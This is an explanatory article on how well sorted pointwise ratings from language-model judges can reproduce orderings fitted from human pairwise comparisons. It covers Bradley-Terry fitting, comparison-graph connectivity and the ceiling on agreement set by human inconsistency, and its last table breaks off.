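# Ranking items from separate language-model ratings, and how far the result can match human comparisons

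## What it means to rank items from ratings given one at a time

Ranking items means ordering them by how much of some quality each one has, such as the clarity of essays, the strength of arguments or the helpfulness of answers to a question. An examiner can rank essays by marking each one separately and sorting the marks, or by comparing them two at a time, picking the better of each pair and building an order from those choices. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do both, and a model used in either way is called a judge.

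Suppose a teacher has 300 essays and wants the order that a group of readers would reach by comparing them. The budget covers one call to the model per essay (a call is one request and its reply), so the model reads each essay alone and returns a number, perhaps from 1 to 5. This number is a pointwise rating, a score the model gives one item without seeing the others. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items, shown together, has more of the quality in question. Rating every essay takes 300 calls, but comparing every pair would take 44,850, since n items form n(n-1)/2 pairs.

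This growth in the number of pairs is the usual reason for settling for ratings. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) gives it as the drawback of comparing exam questions exhaustively once there are hundreds of them. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) reports a cheaper version, in which GPT-5-mini compared 1,000 conference papers in 40 rounds of random pairings, making 20,000 comparisons for about $120. At that rate, all 499,500 pairs would cost about $3,000, and 1,000 single ratings would cost about $6, or less, since a rating call takes in one paper and a comparison takes in two. A fairly thorough set of comparisons therefore costs $120, so cost alone is probably not a reason to rule out comparisons for 1,000 short texts. Cost matters more with a more expensive model or a ranking that has to be redone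 every week. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of this compromise, in which each item is compared with only k others and the number of calls grows with k times n instead of n squared.

The reference ordering is estimated from human comparisons, even though the judge only rates, because people find it harder to rate consistently. A reader who gives an essay a 4 has to decide what a 4 means and keep to it for the rest of the pile. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, repeat the standard argument that choosing between two items is easier for people and gives more consistent data than assigning fixed labels. The question is how closely the sorted ratings can follow the reference ordering.

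### Orders, ties and cycles

A total order ranks one item above the other in every pair. A weak order also allows ties. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, which differs from tying them. If B ties with C and C ties with D, then B ties with D, but the same need not hold for unranked pairs. Suppose three essays are rated 5, 4 and 3, and a cautious user ignores one-point differences. The user doesn't rank the 5 against the 4, or the 4 against the 3, but still ranks the 5 above the 3.

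Sorting items by their ratings always produces a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. Any two ratings are either equal or one is larger, and if one rating exceeds a second and the second exceeds a third, the first exceeds the third. The ranking therefore cannot contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pairwise verdicts can form cycles, whether people or models give them. The absence of cycles in sorted ratings is not evidence of good judgement, because random numbers from 1 to 5 would also sort without cycles.

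Users often need more than a weak order. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that pick training examples for other models. The software keeps the highest-rated answers and breaks ties at random. Three judges scored the same 15,406 answers in several formats. The probability that two answers drawn at random would receive the same score was 50–58% for a yes/no verdict, 24–30% for a 1–5 rating, and 10–14% for a 0–100 rating.

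Even on a 0–100 scale, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found ties on about 67% of pairs. The judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 of the available values. The two studies differ in judge, data and which pairs they count. Two answers from Gondara and colleagues' pool usually respond to different requests, which may differ in difficulty. Landesberg's pairs are answers to the same request, and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores lay between requests, so the scores did little to distinguish such answers. The tie rate (the share of pairs with equal ratings) can therefore be low across a varied collection but high among the items a user must choose between.

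### How human verdicts become scores

Human comparisons need some processing before they yield an order, because people contradict each other and themselves. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. To explain this, he proposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its excellence, and that this impression fluctuates. Many impressions of one sample form a bell curve around a typical value, and Thurstone called the curve's standard deviation the discriminal dispersion. On each occasion, the observer prefers whichever sample makes the better impression. The better sample nearly always wins when the two curves lie far apart but loses fairly often when they overlap, so the share of wins measures the distance between the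 two typical values.

In full, the law reads

S_1 - S_2 = x_12 × √(σ_1² + σ_2² - 2rσ_1σ_2)

Here S_1 and S_2 are the typical values, σ_1 and σ_2 are the two dispersions, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations of the two impressions. x_12 is the share of verdicts for item 1, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. The law has too many unknowns for practical work, so Thurstone simplified it in stages. The last stage, Case V, assumes equal dispersions and no correlation, which reduces the law to S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142 × x_12. If 73% of verdicts favour one text over another, x_12 is about 0.61 and the texts lie about 0.87 dispersions apart. Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, but later users of such models have not always followed this advice.

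Most current work uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with the logistic function:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

The number s_i is the latent score of item i, the unobserved value that best explains the verdicts. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher item 73% of the verdicts, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the differences between scores affect these percentages, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's version usually give very similar results in practice.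 The choice between them therefore rarely matters much for ranking texts.

The model also makes small sets of comparisons usable, because odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B to C at 2.2 to 1, the model puts the odds of A over C at about 6 to 1, even if no one ever compared A with C. Human data depend heavily on this. The argument collection that Ocampo and colleagues used has 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics and 13,952 comparisons, all between arguments on the same topic. If the topics were of equal size, there would be about 40,000 such pairs. The largest of the three collections that Licht and colleagues used has 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, and annotators compared 38,348 of the 6.1 million possible pairs. For the other 99%, the reference ordering depends on the model's assumption that one number per text is enough to predict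 which text people would prefer.

To fit the scores, an analyst looks for the values that make the collected verdicts most probable. Any trial set of scores gives a probability for each verdict; multiplying these together (treating the verdicts as independent) gives the likelihood of the whole collection, and the best scores are those that make it largest. At that point every item's number of wins equals the number the model predicts for it. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets out Zermelo's procedure for getting there:

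1. Give each item a positive strength π_i, which stands for exp(s_i). Any starting values will do.
2. For each item, add up n_ij/(π_i + π_j) over all its opponents j, where n_ij is the number of times i and j met. Divide the item's total wins by this sum. The result is its new strength.
3. Repeat until the strengths stop changing, then sort them.

Newman also rearranged the second step so that the procedure reaches the same answer faster, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), Newman's version is typically the fastest in a family of such procedures. All of these procedures need comparisons that link the items well enough, because otherwise no finite best scores exist.

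Thurstone's observers could not answer "equal", but many annotators can, so we must decide how to treat human ties. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes Rao and Kupper's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Ocampo and colleagues used a simpler method, counting a tie as one win for each side.

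### Six texts and one set of ratings

To see what ratings can recover, suppose people have compared six texts so many times that the latent scores have no error, and a judge has rated each text separately from 1 to 5.

| Text | Human latent score | Judge's rating | Share of people who prefer it to the next text down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5 | 73% |
| B | 1.0 | 4 | 69% |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 55% |
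| D | 0.0 | 4 | 55% |
| E | -0.2 | 4 | 94% |
| F | -3.0 | 1 | – |

The two columns of numbers use different units, but this doesn't affect the ranking, because sorting uses only the order of the ratings. A harsher judge who gave 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would produce the same ranking.

In 9 of the 15 pairs, the two texts have different ratings, and the higher rating always belongs to the text that most people prefer. The other 6 are the pairs among B, C, D and E, which are all rated 4. These four texts can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways that fit the ratings equally well, and only one of them matches the human order. A user who shuffles the tied texts will get the human order about 4% of the time. On average, the shuffle gets half the tied pairs right, which makes 12 correct pairs out of 15. Common measures of agreement treat ties differently, so the judge's score could be 9 pairs out of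 9 or 12 out of 15, depending on the measure.

Some of the six ties lose more information than others. People prefer B to C in 69% of verdicts, to D in 73% and to E in 77%. The ratings lose these clear preferences, so a user who wants the second-best text has one chance in four of picking B from the four tied texts. Among C, D and E, the majorities are only 55% or 60% because the latent scores are close. If a reader compared each pair of these three texts once, and the verdicts followed the model independently, they would form a cycle about 24% of the time, compared with 25% for three texts of exactly equal quality. The scores of C, D and E do differ, but a single reader's verdicts would barely show their order.

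Sorted ratings may fail to reproduce a reference ordering because the judge misjudged a text, or because the scale was too coarse to record a difference the judge could detect. If B and C both get a 4, the tie could have either cause. A judge can also give most items the same few ratings, even when the scale offers more. In Licht and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B rated 935 campaign advertisements for negativity on a 1–9 scale and gave most of them a 1 or an 8.

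The mismatch may also come from the human comparison data. The scores in the table are assumed to be exact, but real scores are estimated from a limited number of verdicts. Without verdicts on other pairs, it would take roughly 400 comparisons of C and D to reduce the margin of error to five points, the difference between 55% and an even split. In the argument collection, one crowdworker judged each pair. Verdicts on other pairs also help to place C and D, but the estimated order of two texts this close could easily be reversed, and a judge that ranked them correctly would then appear to be wrong.

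The remaining source is real ambiguity among the items. Thurstone thought it safe to pool many people's judgments so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the samples. When readers split evenly between two texts, they may find them equally good, or half may firmly prefer one and half the other. The latent scores look the same either way. A finer rating scale might separate B from the texts below it, and more human judgments would make the scores of C, D and E more precise, but neither would make readers agree on a pair that divides them 55 to 45.

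## Checking what the human comparisons can determine

Errors in the reference ordering can make a correct judge look wrong. Licht and colleagues tested for this in their collection of 334 survey answers about immigration, which crowdworkers had compared for how much fear they expressed. They picked 60 pairs on whose order the human reference scores and the ratings from the model Qwen-2.5-72B strongly disagreed. Four people then compared these pairs without knowing which source favoured which answer, and their combined verdict matched the model's order in the vast majority of cases. The four agreed with each other only modestly, two of them were authors, and pairs chosen for extreme disagreement will include some of the worst errors in the reference. Still, these apparent errors occurred even with about 38 comparisons per answer, more than the 20 or so per text in Licht and colleagues' other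 two collections.

The size of such errors depends partly on which pairs people compared. The comparison graph shows these pairs as a network, with items as points and a line between every two items that someone compared. Before checking any judge, an analyst can use the graph to see which pairs the reference can order, and roughly how precisely.

### Groups that no comparison links

Suppose 150 of the teacher's 300 essays are about zoos and 150 are about taxes, and readers only compared essays on the same subject. The graph has two separate pieces. Adding 10 to the score of every zoo essay would leave every predicted verdict unchanged, because readers never compared a zoo essay with a tax essay. The scores would fit equally well whether the zoo essays all ranked above the tax essays, all below them, or anywhere among them. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the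 Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of further data of this kind would help.

Many preference datasets have this structure. The standard ones for language models pair two answers to the same prompt, which leaves answers to different prompts unconnected, as Licht and colleagues note. Arguments on different topics are also unconnected in Ocampo and colleagues' collection. If its 20 topics were equal in size, about 5% of all pairs would lie within a topic, and the human comparisons could not determine an order for the other 95%.

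A judge that rates each argument separately also ranks arguments from different topics against each other, but the human comparisons can't be used to check that part of its ranking. The analyst should therefore measure agreement within each topic and average the results. A single correlation over all 1,271 arguments would depend on arbitrary differences between the topics' zero points.

Some fitting software can hide the problem by adding a penalty that pulls every score towards zero, which produces finite scores from any data. With the two unlinked sets of essays, a typical penalty would centre each set on zero. The output would look like one ranking of 300 essays in which the average zoo essay is exactly as good as the average tax essay, but that equality would come from the penalty, not from readers' comparisons.

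A breadth-first search is an easy way to check for separate groups. It starts from one item, collects every item compared with it, then every item compared with those, and so on. If the search stops before reaching every item, the graph is disconnected. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran this search before fitting their scores in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*.

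### Ford's condition

The Bradley–Terry model needs more than a connected graph to have a single set of finite best scores. Lester Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) gives the exact requirement: however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) does, we must be able to follow arrows from every item to every other. The 2022 paper also shows that the requirement is the same whichever convention sets the zero point of the scores.

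The condition fails if text F in the six-text example loses every comparison, because a group containing only F has then never beaten the other group. Zermelo's procedure computes F's new strength by dividing its number of wins by a positive sum. With no wins, F's strength is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Maximizing the likelihood also gives no finite best score, because lowering F's score always makes its losses a little more probable. The model gives F's loss a probability of 95% if its score is 3 below an opponent's, 99.3% at 5 below, and 99.995% at 10 below. Bong and Rinaldo describe the opposite case, an undefeated item whose best score is plus infinity.

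This is common in small collections. With the latent scores in the six-text table, F would lose all five of its comparisons about 84% of the time if there were one verdict per pair. Even with ten verdicts per pair, it would lose all 50 about 18% of the time.

The analyst may still be able to rank the texts. F goes last, and the analyst can fit the other five without it if they satisfy Ford's condition among themselves. But the data cannot determine how far F is below the rest. If E and F both lost to all the other texts and were never compared with each other, their order would be unknown too.

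A similar failure occurs when a single verdict is the only link between two groups. If that verdict is a win, one group has beaten the other and never lost to it, so the gap between them has no finite best value. If it is a tie, counting it as a win for each side, as Ocampo and colleagues did, makes the gap finite. A penalty would also produce a finite gap, but the size of the gap would depend on the strength of the penalty.

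### How precisely the comparisons fix each difference

Once a fit exists, the next question is how far each estimated difference could be from the truth. This is easier to work out if readers say by how much they prefer a text, instead of only which one they prefer. With 15 win-or-lose verdicts on the six texts, Ford's condition would usually fail, whereas 15 graded preferences always give an answer if they connect the texts. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, work through this version, which goes as follows:

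1. Each comparison of items i and j gives a margin y = s_i - s_j + error. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ².
2. The best scores are those that minimise the sum of (y - (s_i - s_j))² over all comparisons.
3. Setting the derivative for item i to zero gives n_i s_i - Σ_j n_ij s_j = S_i. Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, n_i is the total number involving i, and S_i is the sum of the margins in favour of i.
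4. Written together, these equations are N s = S. The matrix N has the totals n_i on its diagonal and -n_ij everywhere else. It is called the graph Laplacian.
5. Every row of N adds up to zero, so N has no ordinary inverse. If we require the scores to add up to zero, the solution is ŝ = N⁺S, where N⁺ (the Moore–Penrose inverse) reverses N for scores that add up to zero. This solution is unique exactly when the graph is connected.
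6. The sums S have variance σ²N, so the estimated scores have variance N⁺(σ²N)N⁺ = σ²N⁺. The variance of an estimated difference is therefore σ²(N⁺_ii + N⁺_jj - 2N⁺_ij).

The expression in the last bracket is the effective resistance between i and j. It has this name because, if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor, it would be the electrical resistance between the two items (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*). The Laplacian contains only counts of comparisons, so an analyst can calculate the resistances before anyone reads a text.

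Under the rules for circuits, variances add along a chain of comparisons, and m comparisons of the same pair divide its variance by m. Suppose we have 15 comparisons of the six texts, each with an error variance of 1. One plan is to compare only neighbours in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, three times for each of the five pairs. Each neighbouring difference then has a variance of 1/3, and the difference between A and F, the sum of all five, has a variance of 5/3.

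If we compare every pair once instead, A and F have one direct comparison, with a variance of 1. They also have four indirect comparisons, each through one other text and with a variance of 2. To combine independent estimates, we add the reciprocals of their variances. The sum is 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3, so the combined variance is 1/3. The comparisons among B, C, D and E don't reduce it further, because all four texts are compared with A and F in the same way. The same reasoning gives 1/3 for every other pair.

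A third plan uses A as a fixed baseline and compares each other text with it three times. The difference between A and any other text has a variance of 1/3. Two other texts are compared only through A, so their difference has a variance of 2/3.

| How the 15 comparisons are spread | Variance, A against F | Variance, C against D | Average variance over all pairs | Pairs expected in the right order |
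|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours, three each | 5/3 | 1/3 | 7/9 | 90% |
| A as baseline, three each | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 90% |
| Every pair once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 92% |

The last column uses the latent scores of the six texts and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Its values differ much less than the variances do. The chain is least precise about A and F, but their scores are 5 apart and the standard error is about 1.3, so the estimates will hardly ever reverse them. Most of the mistakes come from C, D and E, which are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. Arranging the chain in the right order would require already knowing the answer, but even a chain in random order would get about 89% of pairs right.

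The differences grow with the number of items. If 44,850 comparisons of the 300 essays formed a chain, the estimated difference between the two ends would have a variance of about 2, which is 299 times the variance when readers compare every pair once. If every comparison instead included the same baseline essay, the variance for any two other essays would be only twice as large as when readers compare every pair. Singh and colleagues calculated the overall precision of several designs for up to 512 items, with the same total number of comparisons in each design. The chain was by far the least precise for large collections, while a single baseline and a knockout tournament were both nearly as precise as comparing every pair.

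Adding a few direct comparisons between distant items can remove much of this uncertainty. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek show that comparing two items directly once reduces the resistance between them from R to R/(1 + R), and that no other single new comparison reduces it as much. In the six-text chain, one direct comparison of A with F would cut the variance of their estimated difference from 5/3 to 5/8.

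A win-or-lose verdict is most informative when both texts are equally likely to win. Bong and Rinaldo weight each verdict in the Laplacian by p(1 - p), where p is the chance that the first text wins. The weight is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but about 0.007 for A and F, because almost everyone prefers A.

For 1,500 verdicts on the six texts, the approximate variance for A against F is 0.12 on the chain and 0.08 with every pair, so the chain's variance is now only 1.5 times as large. For C against D, the variance is lower on the chain (0.013) than with every pair (0.018), because the chain uses no verdicts on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. Some schemes choose pairs in stages for the same reason, using early verdicts to find the close ones.

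### Equal numbers of comparisons on different graphs

The same effect appears in real votes. LMArena is a website where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. It ranks models rather than answers, so votes on different prompts can link the models. In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) took the 30 models with the most votes and set aside a fifth of the votes on each pair to fit reference scores. They then drew new sets of comparisons from the remaining votes in two ways.

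Both versions started from a random graph in which each model had ten comparisons. The "local" version then divided the models at random into ten groups of three and made all further comparisons within these groups. The "global" version kept pairing models at random from the whole set. At the largest size, each version had 1,650 comparisons and each model took part in 110 of them, but in the local version 1,500 of the comparisons were within the groups of three.

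Over 200 trials, the global version gave scores closer to the reference and agreed better with the reference's top ten. Yang and Ma attribute the difference to algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. It is zero for a disconnected graph and low when only a few comparisons link one large part of the graph to the rest. For the 15 comparisons of six texts, it is 0.8 with the chain, 3 with a baseline and 6 with every pair. In the largest replay, the median connectivity was about 8 for the local version and 95 for the global one.

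Yang and Ma prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any score is at most a constant times κ(log n)^1.5/√λ. Here λ is the algebraic connectivity, n is the number of items and κ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. This limit differs by a factor of about 3.5 between the two versions of the replay. Adding comparisons never lowers λ, so it never raises the limit. If the initial graph is well enough linked, this remains true even when someone chooses the extra pairs after seeing the first results. Having far more comparisons for some items than for others is therefore not a problem in itself.

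Xu and colleagues ran a related test on 45 language models, using other language models as judges. They kept the total number of comparisons fixed but spread the comparisons over fewer and fewer pairs of models. With a spanning tree, which connects all the models using as few pairs as possible (44 out of 990), the scores correlated at 0.613 with those from the full design. With 88 pairs (8.9%), the correlation was 0.835 for the scores and 0.817 for the ranks.

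After that, the results went up and down, with a rank correlation of 0.909 for 26.7% of the pairs but 0.816 for 35.6%. Xu and colleagues describe only one random selection of pairs at each level, so chance probably explains some of the variation. The test also measures how well the sparse design reproduces the full design's ranking, not whether either ranking is right. Even so, doubling the number of pairs from the bare minimum brought most of the improvement.

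### Large gaps and good links

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine the links in the graph and the gaps between the scores in a single bound. An estimated difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. For any threshold k, the fitted scores therefore order a pair correctly if its margin is at least k and its error is at most k. This leads to

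accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) - D × C/(k² × λ_conn)

Accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. The k that makes the right-hand side largest gives the best bound. C grows with the flexibility of the scoring model and shrinks with more data, D is a constant, and λ_conn measures connectivity. When every item has its own free score, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, λ_conn is equivalent to the algebraic connectivity.

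This bound is loose for the six texts. The subtracted term is an upper limit on the average squared error of a difference, divided by k², so we can use the average variances from the table. At k = 1.8, 8 of the 15 pairs (53%) have a large enough margin. The bound is therefore 53% - 10% = 43% when we compare every pair once, and 29% on the chain, while the expected accuracies are 92% and 90%. We can use the bound to see which factors matter, but it is a poor forecast of a ranking's accuracy.

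Pukdee and colleagues also ran simulations with 16 items. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large. The margins among C, D and E are small, so comparing every pair in the collection determines how C compares with D no better than the chain does.

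Their test on real data is harder to interpret, because four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity, margins and similarity to the test data. They trained four reward models, which learn from comparisons to score any text, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They then tested all four on comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82.2%, followed by those trained on SHP (78.4%), PKU-SafeRLHF (74.8%) and HH-RLHF (74.0%). SHP had the highest connectivity to the test data and UltraFeedback the largest margins, which fits the theory. But the UltraFeedback model also had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data it was trained on, and the PKU-SafeRLHF model did slightly better than the HH-RLHF model despite its dataset's lower connectivity and smaller margins.

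### When the shape of the graph matters

Licht and colleagues made two preliminary checks that seem to point the other way. In the first, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on human comparisons that formed either a highly connected graph or a disconnected one with the same number of items, and found no significant or consistent difference across datasets and models. In the second, they doubled the number of pairs of immigration answers that a language model compared, once by adding new answers and once by adding comparisons between existing ones. Accuracy and correlation with the human scores barely changed.

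The fine-tuning result is probably due to the model learning from the texts themselves, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses only wins and losses and so needs a chain of comparisons between two items to relate them. If a fine-tuned model learns from one group of answers that mentioning danger expresses fear, it can apply this to another group, even if no comparison links the two. The result is therefore encouraging for anyone training a scoring model, but it doesn't make a disconnected reference ordering usable.

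The other result is less surprising given the graph Licht and colleagues started with. People had compared about 11% of all possible pairs of immigration answers, and disconnecting the graph would require removing at least 33 answers. More verdicts from the model reduce the random error in its scores, but they cannot correct a consistent difference between what the model and the crowdworkers count as fear, or remove noise from the human verdicts. In a graph with few links, the same doubling could have had a much larger effect.

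How the comparisons are distributed matters most when a collection consists of several batches with few comparisons between them. Suppose readers compared 150 essays in autumn and 150 in spring, but made only four comparisons across the two batches. Each comparison has a weight of at most 0.25, which it reaches when the essays are evenly matched. The four together therefore leave the estimated gap between the batches with a variance of at least 1, and so a standard error of at least 1. An error of that size would turn an even split into a 73% majority. It would move all the spring essays up or down together relative to the autumn ones, affecting 22,500 pairs, about half of the total. Another 10,000 comparisons within the batches would not bring the standard error below 1, but 100 across them could bring it down to about 0.2.

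In a well-mixed graph, the number of comparisons per text matters more than the graph's shape. If each text is compared with d randomly chosen others, the variance of the estimated difference between two texts is at best about 8/d. The standard error is therefore at best about 0.46 for the immigration answers, which have 38 comparisons each, and about 0.6 for the congressional statements, which have 22. A gap of 0.2, like the one between C and D, is less than half of either standard error, and only more comparisons could settle the order of two such texts.

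## Estimating how much of the human ordering any judge could match

Even a judge that made no mistakes would disagree with some human verdicts. In the six-text example, 55% of readers prefer C to D, so a judge that correctly ranks C above D will disagree with 45% of readers. The human ceiling is the highest agreement any judge could reach, given how inconsistent the human verdicts are. A judge that matches 75% of verdicts has done well if the ceiling is 78% and badly if it is 95%, so an analyst needs to estimate the ceiling before interpreting the judge's accuracy.

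### Four kinds of ambiguity

Readers may disagree about two texts because the texts are nearly equal. In a near tie such as C and D, the same reader may choose differently a week later.

Readers may also disagree persistently. If half of them enjoy jokes in an essay and half find jokes out of place, the group may split evenly even though each reader gives the same answer every time. The latent scores look the same as in a near tie, but asking the same readers again would reveal the difference. The analyst could then fit a separate ordering for each group, and a judge could match either ordering much better than it could match the mixture.

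Some pairs are hard to judge because each text is better on a different criterion. Suppose one essay has better evidence, another is better written, and readers split evenly between them. An editor then improves the first essay, and 73% of readers prefer the new version to the old. If one score per essay could describe readers' preferences, 73% should also prefer the new version to the second essay. If readers still split evenly, one score isn't enough, and asking about evidence and writing separately would probably give more consistent verdicts.

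Finally, human verdicts can form cycles even when every reader is consistent. Suppose a third of readers rank three essays X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of readers then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities, so it can match at most 67% of verdicts on two pairs and 33% on the third, an average of 56%. A judge that compared the essays two at a time could follow all three majorities and match 67%. Cycles also arise by chance when each pair has only one verdict, as with C, D and E, so an analyst should check that the majorities are real before drawing conclusions from a cycle.

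### Neighbours that readers cannot tell apart

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption in theories of preference that indifference is transitive, because people cannot detect very small differences. Under that assumption, someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Luce's example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the person can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

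A semiorder describes this situation with a score for each item and a threshold. One item ranks above another if its score is higher by more than the threshold, and otherwise the pair is unranked. For the six texts, a threshold of 1.1 corresponds to a majority of 75%. At that threshold, A and B are unranked (73% prefer A), and so are B and D (73% prefer B), but A ranks above D (88% prefer A). No set of ratings can reproduce this pattern, because tying B with both A and D would also tie A with D. Methods that output tied ranks have the same problem.

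The same thing happens on a larger scale if the scores of the teacher's 300 essays are evenly spaced, 0.02 apart. Only 50.5% of readers prefer an essay to the next one down, but 99.7% prefer the top essay to the bottom one. Two essays must be about 20 places apart for 60% of readers to prefer the higher-ranked one. A judge that knew the exact order would match about 81% of verdicts over all pairs, but only 50.5% of those on neighbouring essays.

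### The ceiling for the six texts

To match as many new verdicts as possible, a judge should always pick the text with the higher latent score. Its chance of matching a new reader's verdict on items i and j is then

1/(1 + exp(-|s_i - s_j|))

and the ceiling is the average of this number over all pairs. For the six texts, the chances in percent are:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
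| A | 73.1 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| B | | 69.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 98.2 |
| C | | | 55.0 | 59.9 | 96.1 |
| D | | | | 55.0 | 95.3 |
| E | | | | | 94.3 |

The rows add up to 436.3 + 317.2 + 211.0 + 150.3 + 94.3 = 1,209.1. Dividing the total by the 15 pairs gives a ceiling of 80.6%.

The ceiling depends on which pairs are in the test. It is 97% for the five pairs that include F, but 57% for the three pairs among C, D and E. An analyst should therefore calculate the ceiling over the same pairs used to measure the judge's accuracy.

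In the original example, the judge rated B, C, D and E all 4. If we break these ties by tossing a coin, the judge's ranking matches 74.7% of new verdicts, 5.9 points below the ceiling. The ties between B and the other three texts account for 4.6 of these points. Putting C, D and E in the right order would therefore improve the match with individual readers by only 1.3 points.

With real data we don't know the true scores. Using fitted scores in the formula instead usually gives too high a ceiling, because random errors spread the scores out. Checking the fitted order against the verdicts used to fit it also tends to give too high a figure, so the check needs separate verdicts.

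A safer method is to have two readers judge each pair independently. If a share p of readers prefer one text, two readers agree with probability a = p² + (1 - p)², and the share of readers in the majority is (1 + √(2a - 1))/2. Over many pairs of varying difficulty, applying the second formula to the average agreement gives an upper limit on the ceiling. The average agreement itself is a lower limit, because a judge that always picks the text most readers prefer agrees with a reader at least as often as another reader does. For the six texts, two readers agree 73.4% of the time, so the ceiling is between 73.4% and 84.2%.

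### Why accuracy can stall while correlation keeps rising

Two measures of the same judge can look quite different. In Licht and colleagues' study, Qwen-2.5-72B rated campaign advertisements for negativity after seeing five examples. Its ratings matched 81% of the human verdicts and had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the fitted human scores (1 would mean an identical order).

The difference arises because accuracy compares the judge with one noisy verdict at a time. Each fitted score combines about 20 verdicts, so much of the noise averages out. Many of the mismatched verdicts also involve texts close together in the ordering, and swapping neighbours has little effect on a rank correlation.

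A perfect judge could get numbers similar to Qwen's. Suppose the advertisements' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8, and each advertisement has 20 comparisons. A judge that knew the true scores would match about 81% of the human verdicts, and its correlation with the fitted scores would be about 0.93. This doesn't prove that Qwen made almost no errors, because the 1.8 is an assumption. If the true scores varied more than that, a perfect judge would do better on both measures, and Qwen would have more room to improve.

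Accuracy can also understate how much an ordering has improved. On the congressional statements, which people compared for grandstanding, Qwen matched 67% of verdicts and had a correlation of 0.66. DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model that Licht and colleagues fine-tuned on about 32,000 human comparisons, matched 68% but had a correlation of 0.78. If many of these pairs were near ties, even a much better ordering could raise accuracy only slightly.

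### Correcting for an unreliable reference

A correlation has a ceiling too, because errors in the reference lower it. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this ceiling for ratings, using classical test theory:

1. Each rater's score is X = T + e. T is the item's true score, meaning the average over all possible raters, and e is an independent error with mean zero.
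2. The average of k raters' scores has variance σ_T² + σ_e²/k. Its reliability is the share of this variance that comes from the true scores, ρ_k = σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_e²/k).
3. The covariance between the true scores and this average is σ_T². Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which equals √ρ_k. This is the highest correlation a judge that knew every true score could expect.
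4. To estimate a judge's correlation with the true scores, we divide its observed correlation by √ρ_k.

If we know the reliability of one rater, the reliability of k raters is ρ_k = kρ_1/(1 + (k - 1)ρ_1).

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, provides unusually good data for this calculation. About 80 trained raters scored 140 short speeches in English, nearly all by learners of the language. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was 0.371. The correction then gives:

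| Raters averaged in the reference | Reliability | Highest expected correlation for a perfect judge | Expected correlation for one more rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
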